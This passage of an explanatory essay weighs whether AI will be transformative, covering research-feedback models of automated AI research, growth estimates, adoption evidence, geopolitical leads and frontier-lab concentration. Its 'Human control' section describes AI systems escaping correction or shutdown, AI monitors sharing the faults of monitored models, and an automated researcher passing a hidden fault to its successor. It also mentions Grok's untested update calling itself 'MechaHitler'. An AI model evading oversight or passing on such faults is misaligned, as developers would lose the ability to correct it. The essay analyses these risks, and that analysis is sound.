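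Data on how much OpenAI's researchers use AI are less open to interpretation. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from around $50 in April to roughly $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues add that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. They found no public figure for the share itself, so it may have started near zero. Heavy use shows that researchers find the tools worth using, but it doesn't show how much the tools speed up research.

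Outside tests are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the tests distinguish between carrying out research and producing a result that an expert accepts, which the companies' percentages do not.

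METR also tested AI models on a task that is easier to score, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for a speed-up of about 4%. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve an already highly optimised version, and their contributions were small.

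Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that quickly picks the low-hanging apples but leaves people to climb for the rest. A jump from 1% to 26% could then mean that Anthropic has automated the easiest quarter of its research, and that each further quarter will be harder than the last. It could also mean that AI is becoming able to do harder research every few months. The September paper leans towards the second reading and suggests that, within two years, AI could automate most AI projects that now take months, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

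### The research feedback model

Suppose a developer has fully automated AI research but cannot get more chips. It can still improve its software. If better software does the same work with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so the next improvement comes sooner. But the next improvement is probably also harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

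Eth and Davidson (2025) start with a simplified example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The developer can then run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and progress is slowing. If it needs three papers, it takes a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

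The general version needs one number. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, so doubling efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much cumulative research. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, because it grows in proportion to efficiency. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the time:

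next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

With *r* = 1.2 the exponent is −0.2/1.2, or about −0.17, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. With *r* = 0.7 the exponent is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, as in Eth and Davidson's example.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
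|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4½ years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | under 3 months |

If *r* stays above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period, about nine months when *r* = 1.2. Efficiency cannot become infinite in reality, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. The model does not determine whether that happens after three doublings or thirty.

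Values of *r* below 1 can still bring a great deal of change. With *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think this very roughly matches the pace at which the best AI systems improve today through more chips, more money and better software combined. But this progress would start from systems that already match human experts at AI research, so it could still be historic even as it slows.

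Estimates of *r* are rough. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For computer vision, the central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, Epoch's central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Preliminary internal work suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for computer vision. Most of these figures are above 1, but the range for computer vision includes values that imply a slowdown as well as values that imply rapid acceleration.

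### What fixed computing power does

Counting researchers as the only input to research overstates *r* for this purpose. The computing available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the gains came from that extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

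This matters a lot once the supply of chips stops growing. Suppose that labour and experimental computing contribute equally, so that doubling the workforce alone raises research effort by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. With *r* = 1.4, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.64 times as much research as the last. If labour were the only input, the next doubling would take 1.64/2 = 0.82 times as long. With experimental computing fixed, it takes 1.64/1.41 = 1.16 times as long, so progress slows even though *r* is the same. If researchers can do nothing useful without more experiments, adding millions of automated researchers without adding chips achieves very little.

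Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a test needs half as much computing as last year, the same chips can run twice as many tests. The reply works well if small experiments predict what will happen in large models, but less well if researchers have to test ideas near full scale and full scale keeps growing. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

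There is also evidence that software improvements depend on scale. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more computing power, and a developer with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress. But researchers may have found improvements that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips and had little reason to look for other kinds. Without new chips, researchers might look for improvements that don't need more computing power.

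In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) stresses another constraint, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. If a new model takes three months to train, its abilities cannot improve the next round of research after only one month. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which makes such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date, so a limit on generation time would not make an acceleration harmless.

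The assumption of a fixed chip supply isolates what software can do alone, but in practice the supply is not fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in the world's AI computing of about 3.3 times a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. A developer whose feedback fails the test could therefore still speed up as long as someone keeps building data centres.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

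Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists with ties to METR, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, ask whether today's feedback could sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing from outside. In their model the strength of the feedback is the product of three quantities:

- the return to research, which corresponds to *r*;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
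- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much a gain in capability raises research effort, how much research effort raises software efficiency, and how much software efficiency raises capability. The second quantity, the return to research, is set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is put at about 6.5, with capability measured on Epoch's index. Each additional point on the index must then raise research effort by about 15%, since 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

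The actual gain appears to be smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came in that period, productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The feedback would then be somewhat more than half as strong as required.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%, but the developers believed afterwards that the tools had sped them up by 20%. Those tools are now old, but the developers' error is a reason to distrust surveys of this kind. Labour is only one input to research, so research as a whole gains less than the engineers do. If the true gain was twofold, that is only about 4% per point.

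Other errors could push the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. The average also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, which they think is rising. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

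The third premise is therefore unproven for today's systems, but nobody can say with confidence that it will stay unproven. On a related question in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The forecasts are compatible, since AI could do all of the research and still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips.

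### The economy

Standard growth theory gives a reason to expect extraordinary growth if AI can replace most labour. A firm that doubles both its machines and its workers roughly doubles its output, but doubling the machines alone adds less. Workers have always been the slower input to expand, since a person takes about two decades to raise and train. If AI systems do the workers' jobs, investment can expand both inputs, and the extra output pays for the next expansion. Better technology then adds further growth.

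Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the idea in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered growth of roughly 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, at which an economy doubles in under three years. They weighed nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

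Their argument concerns AI that can replace people across the economy, but an acceleration in AI research may produce something narrower. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that raise economic output. AI could become superhuman at mathematics, software and other work that a computer can check, while progress remains slow in jobs where success is harder to define or the necessary data is scarce. AI would then speed up AI research with little visible effect on the economy for some time. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

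Physical processes also take time. Amodei concedes in his essay that cells take time to grow and that some experiments need human subjects, so he expects a century of progress in biology to take years rather than weeks. The September paper acknowledges that the effects are uncertain, partly because new technologies need supply chains, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026). Economists who expect growth of no more than 3% or 4% often have such bottlenecks in mind.

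Brianna Rosen, a scholar of technology and security at Oxford, claims that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI. She has a point about research feedback. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, but electric motors never designed better motors, so the history of electricity offers no example of this disputed mechanism. However, her claim also weakens the case for explosive growth. People who expect AI to multiply the growth rate often note that agriculture and industry did so before. If earlier revolutions are poor guides, that precedent is weaker evidence, and the case has to rest on the models and on measurements of AI itself.

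### Power between states

The September paper warns that a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage for one company or one country. According to InfoCom, it also warns that even the prospect of such an advantage could provoke an international conflict, since a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to act early.

The feedback model shows how a small lead might grow. Suppose one country automates AI research three months before another, and both have the same *r* and a first doubling time of one month. With *r* = 1.2, the leader's software is about 11 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and about 55 times as efficient three months later. With *r* = 0.7, the ratio falls from about 5 to under 3 over the same period, even though the leader is still three months ahead. Whether a modest lead becomes decisive therefore depends heavily on whether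 *r* is above or below 1, and the estimates do not settle which it is.

This calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. A country that steals the leader's model could close the gap in a day, and researchers who change employers take ideas with them. Military power also requires more than efficient software. Software helps most directly in cyber operations, where a better model can attack or defend a network without new factories. A lead in drones or missiles would still require production. To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a country would have to find submarines at sea or disable command systems reliably enough to accept the risk of retaliation against its own cities.

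From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but this monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Nuclear weapons changed history mainly after several states had them. AI could likewise reshape relations between states without leaving any of them permanently in charge, for example if advanced cyberattacks put every country's power grid at risk.

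How any of this would unfold is uncertain. RAND, an American policy institute, therefore advises the United States to keep its options open rather than commit to one plan, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*. A technology that gave one state a decisive advantage would clearly rank near the top. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that AI could make a temporary lead far more valuable than earlier technologies did.

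### Human control

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. It doesn't require fast economic growth or an advantage for any state. It doesn't strictly require research feedback either, since a dangerous system could emerge from slow, ordinary progress. Feedback makes the problem worse by leaving less time to find faults and taking people out of the process of finding them.

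The second effect begins before research is fully automated. A team that receives thousands of changes a day from AI agents cannot catch problems by reading every line of a training program, so it has to rely on tests, samples and other AI systems. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta who co-wrote the September paper, says that monitoring AI agents already requires AI because people cannot keep up, according to 정. If the monitoring model shares the faults of the models it monitors, it may miss the same things. An automated researcher with an undetected fault could also pass it on to the successor it trains.

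The September paper describes a permanent loss of control as possible, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome. Anthropic also writes that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of losing control, though this warning also promotes its product by suggesting how powerful it might become.

Paul Christiano's change of mind is harder to dismiss as marketing. He is a safety researcher who long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was announcing that he would join the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. His statement is some evidence of the risk because it goes against his earlier view, but "meaningful"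 could mean 2% or 20%, and no experiment comparable to METR's measures the probability.

A permanent loss of control over AI would outrank agriculture on irreversibility, whatever happened to national income, and would fit Silver's description of level 10 almost exactly. This part of the case for the highest rank depends least on economics. It depends on whether developers can make AI systems do what people intend and detect when they do not. The growth models and the estimates of *r* are relevant to that question only as a guide to how much time developers have to answer it.

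## The argument that AI is important in an ordinary way

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, and that this will take decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies and think people can stay in control of it. Electricity is at level 8 on Silver's scale, the level the LEAP experts consider most likely for AI by 2040.

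In the long run they expect even more. Asterisk Magazine's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads rapidly to superintelligence. There, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as the industrial revolution led to machines doing most physical work. That comes close to the definition of transformative AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is therefore the wrong word, and perhaps it is. The two camps then disagree less about how large the change will eventually be than about how fast it will come, whether people will keep control, and what governments should do.

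In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. A new model is therefore not evidence for or against their view, whether it is disappointing or impressive.

### Invention, application and adoption

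Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
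| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with real users | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a model to a job |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety worries |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Electrification got stuck at the last stage. While factory owners reorganised, the gains stayed out of the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

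Self-driving cars got stuck at the second. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing itself. Cars also improve through practice, but nobody could put unsafe cars on public roads in large numbers to collect data. Progress took two decades because each round of practice had to wait until the previous one had made the cars safer. Hospitals have similar trouble. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

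The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Learning to drive on real roads therefore need not take two decades, and an AI that needed as little practice as a person could learn much faster. This is a good answer about how long learning takes but a weaker one about how long it takes to prove a car is safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so a company must still drive an enormous distance to show that its cars have fewer of them than human drivers, however quickly the software learned.

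Benchmarks can hide these delays because they measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade. Writing a legal brief is harder to grade because there is no single correct answer, but automating it would change the profession far more. The general problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

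Company demonstrations raise the same problem. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not reported checking whether the agents copied public code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

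High benchmark scores do not favor either camp, because both said in their joint statement that AI could possibly outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's results are consistent with that. The best model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions.

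### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence on which people who expect superintelligence often place mice, humans and future machines. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters for society, and that humans owe most of theirs to tools and accumulated knowledge. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors had before farming, but planes let them cross an ocean in hours. If AI is another such tool, the useful comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

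AI Futures Project answers the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea with a joke paper, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because size has several dimensions, even though a jumbo jet clearly is. The comparison refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence brings power. A brilliant system with no money, permissions or physical equipment can do only what someone lets it do or what it can trick someone into doing.

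Human help no longer improves a good chess program. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes this but predicts that few real tasks are like chess. For example, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Recent evidence challenges both predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models already forecast better than the median member of the public and, if progress continues in a straight line, would match superforecasters in mid-2027. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The essay had already argued that charity is a poor test because people often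 give willingly. Even so, an advantage that large over professionals is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are already near the limit of persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control rests on how they expect organisations to behave. They expect a company to give AI important decisions only after the AI has done well at smaller ones, and to use ordinary safeguards such as audits, automatic shut-offs and the fewest permissions the job requires. AI Futures Project replies with the case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler". Its developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people continued to ask it for facts afterwards. A chatbot's failures are less dangerous than a power station's, but the episode shows that some companies deploy AI before testing it. The joint statement advises against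 giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, but it doesn't predict that everyone will follow that advice.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put a number on the slow view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation is a multiplication:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If an activity accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive.

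Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier research. One study implied that 19.9% of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI. Another, on computer vision, suggested that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of exposed tasks, or about 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the savings from two studies, one of writers and one of customer-service staff, and got 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He thought this might be too high because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered the figure to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

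The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first row below is Acemoglu's estimate, and the others are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| The saving also doubles | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
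| Half of all tasks at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

The formula is accurate only for small changes. In the last row, total costs fall by a quarter, so the same resources would actually produce a third more.

The estimated share of tasks mostly looks too low in light of events since 2024. The 23% figure came from computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas a current language model can take on a new task from written instructions. Models have also progressed from tasks that take people minutes to ones that take many hours. The cost saving is less certain, since AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in METR's 2025 experiment.

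An August 2024 survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows a rough check of Acemoglu's forecast. It found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which translated into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%. Multiplying this by labour's share of costs, as Acemoglu does, gives a gain of roughly 0.07% to 0.5%. The gain by then was therefore between about one year's worth of his forecast and most of his ten-year total.

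Acemoglu also left out scientific discoveries made by AI, because he did not expect them to matter much within ten years. His estimate is therefore a reasonable account of what companies would gain from the AI of 2024, but it is not evidence against an acceleration in research, because he assumed there wouldn't be one.

### Bottlenecks

Even very capable AI may add little if part of a job still needs a person. Suppose a report takes ten hours and AI takes over eight of them. A person can then finish five reports in the time one used to take, or about 3.3 if they spend an hour checking the AI's work on each. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, output per hour rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the work can therefore at most double output.

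By the same formula, going from 80% to 95% automation raises the limit from five to 20, and full automation removes it. Companies could see modest gains for years and then large ones as the last few tasks are automated. Both camps accept that gains could be modest for years. According to the joint statement, AI will behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. Until then, workers whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks, but strong AGI could do those too.

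Proponents of the slow view often cite radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when he spoke. Narayanan doubts that the bottleneck formula fully explains this, since nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. For example, a hospital also needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

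In an October 2026 Korea Times column, *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher applied similar reasoning to whole economies. AI could raise productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, but would do little for care, construction or hospitality. Even if AI doubled productivity in the first three sectors, the researcher argued, total output would rise by only 20%.

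The 20% figure depends on customers buying twice as much from those sectors at the old prices. If they want the same mix of goods and services as before, the economy needs 10% less labour to produce it, and moving the spare workers elsewhere raises total output by about 11%.

But a gain of "only" 20% would be large. It is 30 times Acemoglu's estimate, and spread over ten years it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the American rate. The column is right that one such gain wouldn't sustain the 10–15% annual growth it says Dario Amodei predicts, but its list of sectors leaves out software, education and government offices. The author's own research group estimates that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable to automation, which is hard to reconcile with effects confined to a fifth of the economy.

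### Adoption, output and jobs

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) judged in May that the overall picture favoured the slow view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. These figures rule out a very fast economic transformation so far, but the early years of a slower one would barely show in national statistics.

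Surveys of companies show more change. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, half of American firms would be using it by about 2031. But a firm may answer yes because a few employees use a chatbot.

Wider use of AI has not yet led more companies to report higher profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. A long period of learning and reorganisation could explain this, but so could competition, if companies passed their savings on to customers. In that case, the earnings figure would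 understate the benefit to the economy.

Software offers a cleaner test, because researchers can observe both the coding and the finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Each release therefore involved up to about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match, so there is little sign that the extra coding produced more ambitious releases that users noticed. More likely, testing, reviewing and deciding what to build have become the bottleneck. This is the best recent evidence for the slow view, because AI has advanced furthest in programming and has been adopted quickly there.

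Studies disagree about AI's effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, report that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, used Danish records for 11 exposed occupations and found no measurable change in pay or hours for workers who adopted chatbots.

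Both results may be right. The Danish data stop before the current generation of agents, and an average across all ages can hide a fall among beginners. If AI does the routine work that companies used to give to new graduates, graduate hiring would fall first and experienced staff would keep their jobs. Some of the American gap may have other causes, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Neither study shows the mass unemployment that some executives predict, but a gap of 19% is large for a technology whose effects are supposed to take decades.

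### Is AI exempt from the usual delays?

AI is already spreading faster than electricity did, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own, while electricity required new power stations and cables.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI isn't the same as using it. According to their guide, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

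The two sides give very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The questions clearly differed, and either number alone would mislead readers about how fast medicine is changing.

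AI Futures Project argues that the average rate of adoption matters less than how quickly the most aggressive adopters use AI. In its scenario, the important users are AI developers, governments and armed forces. A developer can use a new model for research the day the model finishes training, without waiting for a hospital or a court to change its procedures. Only a few companies therefore need to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research, so slow adoption by hospitals is not evidence against that happening.

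This is the biggest gap in the case for a slow transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that however fast methods improve, the effects on society still depend on deployment. They also think laboratories alone cannot produce AGI, because AI must learn from real work in real organisations. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in isolation from the real world.

AI might also remove some of its own bottlenecks, by learning from fewer examples, redesigning workflows or helping officials cut red tape. The guide's best counterexample is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. AI could help write a replacement system, but somebody would still have to pay for it and persuade everyone involved to switch. Businesses face fewer such obstacles, because a new company can organise itself around AI from the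 start and take customers from older rivals without having to persuade those rivals to change.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest on deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A small group with a capable model could attack a hospital's network before the hospital had adopted AI itself. Their view of misuse therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers if governments invest in resilience. Their economic forecast doesn't support that claim, and Thompson, for example, accepts the forecast but rejects the claim.

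### What would prove either side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the joint statement that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. According to a footnote in the guide, they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the strong form of research feedback. If they are wrong, they expect to be more than slightly wrong, because the parts of their view depend on one another.

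As of November 2025, *AI 2027*'s median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, and it considered strong AGI more likely than not within a decade. If 2035 passes without strong AGI, this view will have lost much of its support, though a median leaves half the probability for later years. Continued unreliability at simple tasks would also count against it. *AI 2027* expects AI to be able to handle an errand such as booking a flight without occasional disasters, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

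Neither side expects the next few years to settle the dispute. Both think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will look much as it did in 2025. Some of the authors attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none.

Automating AI research could provide an earlier test. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI does all of that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back. If a developer hands nearly all its research to AI and its models improve no faster than before, that will be strong evidence for the slow view. A sharp acceleration will be evidence against it, even if most offices have barely changed.

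## How few frontier developers there are, and what follows from that

Step 2 of the argument is that a few companies decide how to build frontier AI. Whether that is true depends on which companies "few" refers to, not on who is right about AI's importance. They could be the companies that can train a leading model, those that can match one some months later, or those that control the chips and data centres that all developers need.

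### Who can train a leading model

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, counts three or four such companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The essay, by a former engineer at a frontier developer, dates from early 2026, and Meta has since rejoined the leaders. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

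GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023. Epoch found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

That is evidence of fierce competition but not of new competitors, since three companies could account for all 17 changes. The seven-week figure also describes the leads of models rather than companies, because a developer that overtakes its own model ends that model's lead but stays in first place.

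The cost of competing keeps most others out. OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion more in 2027, according to press reports cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The largest initial share sale in history, Anthropic's in November, raised $81.3 billion, slightly less than OpenAI's combined shortfall for those two years. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, extrapolated the growth in training to 2030 and projected a single run using 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power (roughly what a city of a million people uses) and hundreds of billions of dollars.

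Money isn't enough, though. Meta hired leading researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote, still trailed. jhallard attributes the leaders' position to several feedback loops. Customers choose the best models and their use provides training data, revenue attracts investment that pays for chips, and better coding models help engineers build the next model. The essay claims these loops can make small leads insurmountable, which is hard to reconcile with a median lead of seven weeks. The loops better explain why the lead keeps passing among the same few companies.

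### Who can catch up

Of the models behind the frontier, open-weight ones are the easiest to track because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far they trail the best closed models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own estimate of the gap in hacking ability.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
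|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

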